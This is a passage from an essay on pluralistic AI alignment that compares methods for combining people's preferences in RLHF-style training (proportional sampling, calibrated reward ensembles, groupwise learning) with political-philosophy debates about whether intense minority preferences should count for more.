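- **Monotonicity:** moving a response up someone's ranking never makes it less likely.
- **Pareto efficiency:** if everyone prefers one response to another, the policy favours it.
- **Population-proportional alignment:** each response gets at least a certain fraction of the probability that its first-choice supporters would earn by their numbers.
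- **Population-bounded manipulability:** the most a group can gain for its favourite by misreporting depends on the group's size.

RLHF and NLHF without a KL penalty fail the last two. Choosing a randomly drawn person's favourite response meets all four, but win probabilities don't always reveal how many people rank each response first.

They do give an upper limit. People who like a response best vote for it in every comparison, so their share of the population can't exceed its lowest win probability against any rival. Kim and colleagues calculate this limit u for each response and set

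π(y) = u(y) / (sum of u over all responses).

With only M and N, the limits are 80% and 20%, so the policy matches the population exactly. The method needs no group labels or rater identities. But it gives N a 20% chance however much the minority has at stake.

With more responses, the match can be poor. Kim and colleagues prove that, with m responses, no method based on pairwise win probabilities can guarantee every response more than 2/m of its proportional share in every population. With 20 responses, the most a method can guarantee is a tenth of that share.

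Duplicates can also distort the result. Suppose people like four wordings of N equally. Each wins 20% of comparisons with M and half of those with the other wordings, so each has a limit of 20%. M's limit is 80%, so the four wordings together now get half the probability. If the extra wordings were clearly worse than the original, they would lose to it every time and get no probability.

The formula takes compromises into account, which counting only first choices would not. In the earlier example with 100 equal groups and a compromise worth 0.9 to everyone, the compromise wins 99% of comparisons with any group's favourite, so the formula gives it about half the probability. Average utility is then about 0.45, compared with 0.01 from choosing a random person's favourite and 0.9 from always choosing the compromise.

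Proportionality also rules out Condorcet consistency, since a rule can't give one response all the probability and still leave some for the others. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that gradually shifts probability towards the responses with the highest limits. They tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, using simulated comparisons. The win rate is against a policy that picks films at random:

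| Method | Win rate | Lowest fraction of its proportional share that any film got |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| NLHF | 77.1% | 0 |
| Proportional | 59.9% | 0.49 |
| Proportional, shifted fully to the top film | 77.8% | 0 |

Misreporting raised the probability of a group's favourite film by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and 1.2 under NLHF. With a moderate setting of the proportional method, the gain was less than 0.1 points.

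The results were less clear in experiments that trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model. On questions about favourite colours, the proportional method beat the original model 62% of the time, compared with 86% for direct preference optimization. The least well-served colour got 9% of its proportional share, compared with practically nothing. On prompts where simulated groups preferred different writing styles, the two methods' win rates were within a percentage point, and the lowest share rose from 38% to 50%. None of these experiments measured utility, so a lower win rate doesn't show that people were worse off on average.

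### A set of rewards that matches the disagreement

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several reward models and weight each one. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that prefer the first equals the share of raters who do. For the 80/20 population, a model that prefers M could have 80% of the weight and one that prefers N the other 20%.

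The method needs several raters per pair to estimate these shares, but it doesn't need the raters' identities. Each new reward model trains on the errors left by the previous ones. The researchers prove that the number of models needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the average squared error that developers will accept.

On four datasets, sets of two to four reward models matched raters' disagreements more closely than any single model can if it always picks the same option from each pair. This is a fairly weak comparison, because a single ordinary Bradley–Terry model can also predict an 80–20 split. The advantage of several models is that developers can train a different policy on each.

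Developers with several policies can draw one at random for each answer, which gives the 80/20 population the same result as proportional influence. They can also show users answers from every policy, combine the answers into one, or let users choose a policy. A chatbot could avoid most of the conflict by giving ordinary admissions advice and adding a sentence about the Pell Grant.

The weights still don't measure intensity. The models also may not correspond to real groups of people, because many mixtures of preferences can produce the same votes.

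They also propose removing reward models that disagree with the population much more than necessary, to keep out extreme views. This could remove the minority altogether, because the filter can't distinguish a dangerous view from an urgent need. If M against N were the only comparison, the model that prefers N would disagree with raters 80% of the time and the model that prefers M only 20%. A filter that excludes any model with more than three times the lowest disagreement rate would leave only the model that prefers M.

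### Learning one policy for many groups

A chatbot with user accounts may already have enough information to give different people different answers. Brodkey and colleagues use such information in groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF), published in October 2026. Developers list the groups in advance and need only one comparison per rater if they know which groups the rater belongs to.

If no one belonged to more than one group, developers could run NLHF separately for each. But someone can be over 45, a parent and new to coffee, and ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 combinations, most with few raters. GLHF avoids dividing up the data this way:

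1. It keeps a policy and a weight for each group, starting from a common policy.
2. When a rater arrives, it blends the policies of that rater's groups according to their weights.
3. The rater compares two responses. In the more efficient version, the first comes from the blended policy and the second is a random alternative.
4. Each of the rater's groups shifts its policy towards the winner. A group's weight rises if its policy would have done better than the blend in that comparison, and falls if it would have done worse.
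5. After training, a new user gets the average of all the blends that the algorithm would have used for someone in the same groups.

With enough data, no single fixed policy within the KL limit beats the GLHF policy on average among the members of any listed group. Brodkey and colleagues then apply the population-wide distortion bound to each group. If raters follow Bradley–Terry with β = 5, every group gets at least 1/2.53 of the average utility its own best fixed policy would give it. The guarantee is stronger for groups whose members agree, and the loss approaches zero if nearly all of them share a favourite response that the KL limit allows.

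Smaller groups need more data, because the error depends on how many raters a group contributes. Adding groups to the list increases the error only slightly, because the error depends on the number of groups only through its logarithm.

Good results for every group don't always mean good results for the whole population. Suppose there are three equally common types of user, and each gets a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from response B. One group contains the first two types and another contains the last two. A policy that gives A only to the middle type delivers half the possible utility to each group but only a third overall, because both groups count the same well-served people. Developers can avoid this by including the whole population as one of the groups.

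In the coffee-rating experiment, the worst-off group's average distortion was 1.28 under NLHF and 1.08 under GLHF. The same GLHF algorithm without group information reached 1.25, so most of the improvement came from knowing people's groups. GLHF's distortion for the whole population was 0.992, which can fall below 1 because the benchmark gives everyone the same mix of coffees and GLHF does not.

The gain over an even mix of the coffees, at 1.12, was much smaller. In a second experiment, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six answers to a science question as each one. Worst-group distortion was 1.07 for GLHF, 1.36 for NLHF and 1.74 for an even mix, which often included wrong answers. These simulated raters had fairly predictable tastes tied to the traits that defined the groups, so real users would probably be harder to serve.

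### When the groups don't match the need

Suppose the developer of the admissions chatbot can't see family income but knows which students attend certain schools. Of 100 students, 25 attend these schools, including 10 who urgently need N and 15 who slightly prefer M. If each student always chooses the option they prefer, M wins 60% of comparisons within this group, so GLHF gives all 25 students M. Yet N's average utility in the group is 0.40, and M's is 0.03. GLHF has the same problem as NLHF here because the students who urgently need N are a minority within their own group.

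Dividing raters into finer groups would help only if developers could observe the relevant trait. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues note that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that the same person's preferences vary with context. Clustering raters by their votes does not rely on demographics, but it needs more data from each person. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) recommends keeping groups' preferences separate during reward learning, though its tests used controlled data and fixed assumptions about the clusters.

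Letting users choose is simpler when they know what they need, but a student who has never heard of the Pell Grant may not ask for advice about it. Very fine personalisation could also create echo chambers, which is one reason Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues prefer a small set of policies.

Sometimes everyone has to share a policy. A rule about when to refuse dangerous requests can't depend on what the person asking prefers, because other people would bear the harm. If M and N were rules of this kind, a developer who knew only the 80–20 vote would have to choose without knowing the stakes. Giving N with probability q changes average utility from 0.04 to

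0.04 + 0.16q if the minority is intense, or 0.04 − 0.03q if it is mild.

Protecting the minority therefore works like insurance, with a small loss if the minority isn't intense and a large gain if it is. If these were the only two possibilities, giving N would raise expected average utility whenever the chance of an intense minority was above 3 in 19, or about 16%. The developer wouldn't have to measure anyone's intensity, but would need some reason to think this minority might be intense.

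## Should intense preferences count for more, and can they be compared between people?

A developer who knew exactly how much M and N mattered to everyone could still give each person an equal vote instead of judging M and N by average utility. Political theorists have long argued over the same choice, because elections also count votes without recording how much each voter cares.

### An apathetic majority and an intense minority

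In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), the political scientist Robert Dahl imagined that just over half of the people slightly prefer one policy while just under half strongly prefer another. He thought that people who accept majority rule when everyone cares equally might find it intolerable in this case. Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, quote this passage and object that Dahl appealed to political stability and gave no ethical reason for abandoning majority rule in such cases.

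Dahl concluded that no constitutional or procedural rule could solve the problem of intense minorities and mild majorities, according to Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of graduate students' notes on his book. Giving every US state two senators, for example, gives people in small states extra weight whether or not they care more. An alignment rule that favours small groups has the same defect. Dahl thought minorities were protected mainly by values that most citizens share, which keep the majority from wanting anything too harmful to them.

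Kendall and Carey give the example of two couples deciding how to spend an evening. Three of the four people don't much mind, but Mr Smith is exhausted and can't face anything except sitting and chatting. Some theorists would say that he should obviously have his way, because it is fairer and avoids a quarrel. Kendall and Carey deny that a preference should win just because it is intense. They are more concerned with cooperation, since a majority that ignores how others will react may lose help it needs to achieve its goals. They want a political system in which each side can correctly anticipate the other's reactions, and they doubt that voters can do this through an election.

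Applied to alignment, their argument favours having representatives of different groups negotiate a model's rules, instead of pooling clicks from raters who never meet. However, such negotiation protects people according to how much trouble they can cause. Low-income students who quietly stop using an admissions chatbot, for example, don't threaten anyone's plans. Dahl's account of democracy raises a similar worry. *Polyarchy & Participation* (Krouse, 1982) describes it as an account in which organised minorities bargain with each other while most people are apathetic. An intense minority that isn't organised would have little to bargain with.

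Elections give intensity some influence because each vote covers many issues. Seth Hill argues in *Response to Kirby Goidel, Nicholas T. Davis, and Keith Gaddie’s Review* (2023) that politicians who care only about winning will sometimes side with an intense minority. Its members may vote on that issue alone, while the mild majority decides on other grounds. Legislators can also trade votes, which is why James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argue in *The Structure of the Models* that a voting rule must be judged over many decisions. In the 80/20 population, the minority would need 31 majority members to switch to N. Each would give up only 0.05, so a small favour on another issue could persuade them.

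Raters of language models can't choose which pairs they judge, and they can't trade a vote on tone for someone else's vote on financial aid.

### The case for adding up intensities

One argument for counting intensity starts from equality. Hyland's *Majority rule* defends majority rule using Dahl's principle that everyone is equally entitled to have their interests considered and weighed. But weighing interests equally leads to majority rule only if people have about the same amount at stake. In the 80/20 population, the majority's interests in M add up to 4 and the minority's interests in N add up to 20, so the principle favours N.

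The economist John Harsanyi gave two more arguments in the 1950s. In the first, an impartial person chooses a policy without knowing who they will be, with an equal chance of being anyone. M offers this person an 80% chance of a utility of 0.05, and N offers a 20% chance of a utility of 1. Each response's expected utility equals its average utility, so someone who maximises expected utility chooses N.

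His second argument is a theorem. Suppose each member of a society, and the person choosing for all of them, follow the standard rules for choosing among gambles. Suppose also that the chooser is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. The chooser's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. In the 80/20 population, N wins if a minority member's weight is more than a fifth of a majority member's, and M wins if it is less. Anyone who accepts Harsanyi's assumptions therefore still has to decide how to compare one person's units of utility with another's.

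If the weights are equal, this view favours training on utility gaps in common units, but that doesn't guarantee protection for an intense minority. If there were more than 400 majority members instead of 80, their gains from M would total more than 20 and M would win, although each minority member would still lose 20 times as much as any majority member gained. Critics say that this treats people as parts of one person, whose gains in one place make up for losses in another.

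Utilitarians can reply that everyone accepts at some point that small benefits to many people can outweigh a large loss to a few. People drive to a slightly better restaurant even though driving carries a small risk of death. A rule that never allowed such trades would forbid most of what societies do.

### Equal say

Some theorists would keep majority rule even when preferences differ greatly in intensity. Others doubt that the extreme case often arises. The political theorist Henry Mayo, quoted by Kendall and Carey, conceded that it would be unfair for a bare, lukewarm majority to overrule passionate dissenters, but he thought this wouldn't happen, except possibly to alienated or permanent minorities. With equal votes, nobody has to convince an official that they really care, and people who are good at displaying their feelings don't gain extra influence. These arguments favour majority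 rule, and so NLHF.

As a compromise, Casella and Gelman (2008), in *A Simple Scheme to Improve the Efficiency of Referenda*, propose giving each voter one vote on each of several proposals, plus a single bonus vote to add wherever they like. Everyone has the same voting power, but they can use some of it where they care most. If the whole minority in the 80/20 population used its bonus votes on N and the majority used theirs elsewhere, M would still win 80 to 40. A bonus vote can at most double a minority's votes on a proposal, so only minorities larger than a third can win this way.

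The argument for equal say is strongest when a vote is a way of exercising power. If an election were only a measurement, a government could save money by polling a random tenth of the electorate instead of letting everyone vote. The result would hardly change, but most citizens would reasonably object. Hired labellers are much more like survey respondents. They usually judge answers for other people to use, and most users never rate anything. Weighting labellers' judgements by intensity doesn't take away a right they had. But if a developer invites the public to decide what a model should refuse to do, participants can reasonably expect equal votes.

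### Fanatics and expensive tastes

The essay collection *Preferences* presents two opposite views. William James held that we should satisfy any demand, however slight, unless it conflicts with someone else's. John Rawls held that the strength of a desire does not show that we should satisfy it, just as the strength of a conviction does not show that it is true.

Rawls's point matters because adding up utilities can give a few people a lot of power. Five people who would each lose 1 from M outweigh the 80 who would each gain 0.05. That seems reasonable if the five are students who need the Pell Grant, but less so if they are fanatics who can't bear to see a rival view mentioned. The political scientist Thomas Schwartz complained that favouring intense preferences means favouring the bigoted, the greedy and the meddlesome. Shapiro adds in *Collusion in Restraint of Democracy* that people with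 intense preferences and plenty of resources can easily hijack public deliberation.

Harsanyi's answer was to leave some preferences out of the sum, including those that come from sadism, envy or malice. A developer who followed him would need to know why raters preferred a response, which pairwise data don't record. Ignoring intensity wouldn't stop fanatics from prevailing either, since they would win every vote if they were in the majority.

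The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised a different problem. He imagined a man who deliberately cultivates a taste for plovers' eggs and vintage claret. The man then needs more money than others to be equally satisfied, but it seems unfair to make them pay for it. Likewise, a user who has learned to find every informal phrase unbearable could pull a model's style away from what everyone else likes. Dworkin's remedy was to give people fair shares of resources and let them pay for their own tastes. For a chatbot, this might mean giving all users the same control over their own settings. A utilitarian can reply that the user's distress is real however it arose, and that developers rarely know which tastes people chose.

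### Preferences about other people's lives

Dworkin also separated personal preferences, which concern what someone gets for themselves, from external preferences, which concern what other people get. He imagined a town choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre. Some people who never swim support the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts their support, swimmers benefit from both their own preferences and their admirers' preferences, which Dworkin called double counting.

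External preferences can change the result in the 80/20 population. Suppose 30 of the majority also object, with a strength of 0.6, to chatbots telling anyone about government aid. Their objections add 18 to M's total of 4, so M now wins by 22 to 20. If external preferences were left out, N would win again. Leaving them out can also make an intense minority lose. If 20 people wanted N only because it refused other people's questions about contraception, Dworkin would give their preference no weight.

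In *The Status of Well-Being*, the philosopher Scanlon (1996) gives a related reason to distinguish strong preferences from large benefits. Someone may want a distant star to have a particular chemical composition, or hope that a stranger they admire will succeed, but getting this may not make their own life any better.

This view supports asking raters which response they would want for themselves, and personalising answers where possible. It works less well for rules that apply to everyone. A parent who rates answers about self-harm may be thinking of other people's children, and a developer would be foolish to ignore that concern just because it is external.

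Such a parent is also judging which answer is safer. In *Intense Preferences, Strong Beliefs and Democratic Decision-Making* (1988), Peter Jones asks whether intensity should count for judgements as it ideally would for wants. If 80 raters think a medical answer is probably right and 20 are furiously certain that it is wrong, their fury is not evidence against the answer, so developers should check it against the medical literature instead of adding up feelings. This objection to counting intensity is weaker when raters know how reliable they are, because their confidence can then help to identify the better answer, though it still doesn't measure how much anyone stands to gain.

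### Needs that people no longer feel

Much of the protection minorities have doesn't depend on how strongly they feel. Freedom of religion covers people who rarely attend services, and a hungry person's claim to food doesn't lapse if they stop complaining.

In *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon (1975) distinguishes subjective standards, which rely only on people's own preferences, from objective standards, which don't. He argues that subjective standards often give the wrong answer about whose claims are most urgent. For example, a man might be willing to go hungry to build a monument to his god, but that doesn't make his claim to other people's help with the monument as strong as his claim to their help in getting enough to eat would be.

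The economist Amartya Sen pointed out the opposite problem, that people with urgent needs can have weak preferences. People who have long been poor or oppressed may learn to want little, because hoping for more would be painful. One of his examples was a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which widowers were far more likely than widows to report poor health, although widows were a notably deprived group.

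Adaptation can reverse the result in the 80/20 population. If the low-income students have given up on college, they might value learning about the Pell Grant at only 0.1. Their total for N would fall from 20 to 2, and M would win with 4. Asking how strongly they care, timing their answers or offering them money would not fix this, because the preference itself has weakened, even though the grant would still pay for their education.

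A utilitarian could count what the students would want if they fully understood their options. Harsanyi favoured informed preferences of this kind. Scanlon doubts that they add much to the explanation of why the grant is valuable. If understanding the grant would make the students want it, its benefits already seem to explain its value.

He argues that moral claims usually depend on measures of well-being other than the ones people use to judge their own lives. Two such measures are Rawls's primary goods, which include income, liberties and the social bases of self-respect, and Sen's capabilities, which are what a person is able to do or be, such as staying healthy or taking part in social life. Two people can be equally well off by either measure even though one is much happier, because these measures cover only what social institutions have a duty to provide.

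Under the corresponding alignment rule, the developer first decides what users are entitled to, such as being told about need-based aid when they ask how to pay for college. Raters' preferences then determine tone, length and everything else those entitlements leave open.

This protects students who have adapted and those who never rated anything, but someone has to write the list, and a secular developer might leave out what matters most to a devout user. Scanlon conceded in 1975 that the reasons for using objective standards seemed inconclusive and possibly circular. We may call a need urgent because we already think others ought to meet it.

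### Can anyone compare two people's utilities?

Adding up intensities also assumes that a preference of intensity 0.05 in one person is a twentieth as strong as a preference of intensity 1 in another. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could establish this. He retold a story about a Brahmin who rejected utilitarianism because he considered himself ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy for the claim but saw no scientific way to refute it. He was willing to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, but only as a moral assumption.

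A sceptic of this kind would probably stick to methods that use only the direction of each choice. But Morgan, in his reply to Dahl, called similar doubts about judging intensity "peculiar", and people often make such comparisons. Most of us are confident that losing a college education is worse than reading a dull paragraph. The comparison doesn't have to be precise in the 80/20 population, where N is better as long as a unit of utility for the minority is worth more than a fifth of a unit for the majority. Refusing to compare isn't neutral, since the developer still has to choose a response, and following the majority can let a slight preference override a desperate one.

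Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three modest conditions: it respects unanimous preferences, ranks any two options using only how people rank those two, and doesn't simply copy one person's ranking. Sen later showed that this remains true even if we know the relative sizes of each person's own utility gaps, as long as we can't compare those gaps between people.

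In 1977, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers studied which rules are possible if we can compare gains and losses between people, but not how well off they are overall. Under this assumption, adding a constant to all of one person's utilities must not change the ranking of options. They proved that a rule must then rank options by total utility if it treats everyone alike, prefers any change that helps someone and hurts nobody, and meets Arrow's condition about ranking two options. For a fixed population, this is the same as ranking by average utility.

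An example with two people shows why. Option X gives Ann a utility of 5 and Ben 0, while option Y gives Ann 3 and Ben 2. Ben's zero point is arbitrary, so we can add 3 to both of his utilities. X now gives Ann 5 and Ben 3, and Y gives Ann 3 and Ben 5. The options differ only in who gets which amount, so a rule that treats people alike must rank X and Y equally. For the same reason, any two options with equal totals tie, and raising anyone's utility in one of them breaks the tie in favour of that option, which now has the larger total.

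| What we can compare between people | What the rule can use |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Rankings, or gaps within one person, so Arrow's result still applies |
| Gains and losses | Total or average utility |
| Who is better or worse off, but not by how much | Rules that put the worst-off first, given some further conditions |

The theorem shows what developers can do with comparable gaps, but not how to get them. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* cites the theorem to support using average utility. To make the gaps comparable, the paper assumes that all raters need the same amount of evidence before deciding, which it notes is equivalent to giving everyone the same choice sharpness β in a Bradley–Terry model. In both cases, the comparison between people comes from the model's assumptions, and the votes and response times cannot confirm it.

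### What rescaling treats as equal

Without a shared unit for comparing people's utilities, developers can put everyone on the same scale. The simplest way is to rescale each person's utilities for M and N to run from 0 to 1. Everyone in the majority then gets 1 from M and 0 from N, and everyone in the minority gets the reverse. The average utility is 0.8 for M and 0.2 for N, which equals the share of people who prefer each, whether the minority's preference is intense or mild.

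Dividing each person's gaps by their largest gap across many prompts can preserve some of the difference in intensity. If majority members have a gap of 1 on some other prompt, their preference for M stays at 0.05 and N still wins. But if they care only slightly about everything, with no gap above 0.05, their preference for M becomes 1 and the result again depends only on how many people prefer each response.

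Different scales can also give different winners for the same people. Suppose there are ten pairs of responses, one of which is M and N. Each majority member has a gap of 0.05 between M and N, a gap of 1 on one other pair, and no gap on the remaining eight. Each minority member has a gap of 1 on all ten pairs, perhaps because they rely on the chatbot for everything.

| What we make equal for everyone | Total for M | Total for N | Winner |
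|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; use the original utilities | 4 | 20 | N |
| The gap on this pair | 80 | 20 | M |
| The largest gap on any pair | 4 | 20 | N |
| The sum of gaps over all pairs | 3.8 | 2 | M |
| The standard deviation of gaps | 12.6 | 20 | N |

The standard deviations assume that the two responses appear in random order, so that positive and negative gaps average out to zero.

Each row reflects a view about equality. Using the original utilities gives equal weight to equal benefits. Equalising the gap on one pair gives everyone the same say on each question, while equalising the largest gap treats everyone's most important concern as equally important. Equalising the sum gives everyone the same total weight. Minority members then lose because they have many needs, and each need gets only a tenth of that weight.

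Some earlier methods rescale people's preferences without presenting this as a moral choice. Bradley–Terry training with certain choices puts each person's percentile rankings on the same scale. Ge and colleagues give everyone's list of weights the same length.

Rescaling also makes the result depend on which responses are available. Suppose we rescale utilities over the responses to a single prompt, then add a response worth −0.95 to each majority member and 0 to each minority member. The majority's range grows from 0.05 to 1, so its rescaled preference for M over N drops from 1 to 0.05. N now wins, even though nobody would choose the new response.

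The best defence of rescaling is Robbins's moral assumption that people should be treated as equally capable of satisfaction. Without evidence that one person is capable of more than another, this seems fairer than accepting the Brahmin's claim. Rescaling also reduces the influence of people who habitually use extreme numbers. But some people do have more at stake than others, and giving everyone the same scale hides this.

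Both effects occur when Whitfill and Slocum divide what each labeller would pay for better responses by the standard deviation of that labeller's payments. In the earlier example, a dollar was worth six times as much to low-income students as to high-income customers, and M won by $80 to $67. If the two groups' underlying utility gaps have the same standard deviation, the division cancels the difference in what a dollar is worth to them, and N wins by five to one. But M wins again if the standard deviation of the students' utility gaps is more than five times that of the customers'. For example, if students have a gap of 1 on every pair and customers have a gap of 0.05, M wins by 80 to 20.

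Whitfill and Slocum describe the division as "without loss". They cite a theorem that multiplying all the rewards in one preference by the same positive number leaves its ranking of models unchanged. The theorem applies to a single person's preference, and it justifies the division if all the labellers are estimating the developer's preference in different units. It doesn't justify multiplying each person's rewards by a different number and then adding them up, because that can change the combined ranking.

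They also check that, after the division, the pooled payments form a smooth, single-peaked distribution, and conclude that combining labellers hasn't caused problems overall. But the division gives every labeller's payments the same spread, so this check can't show whether some labellers had more at stake.

A developer could instead divide each labeller's payments by what that person would pay to avoid an hour's wait. This would correct for wealth without erasing differences in how much people care overall. But it would treat an hour's wait as equally bad for everyone, including a student with two jobs and a customer with a free afternoon.
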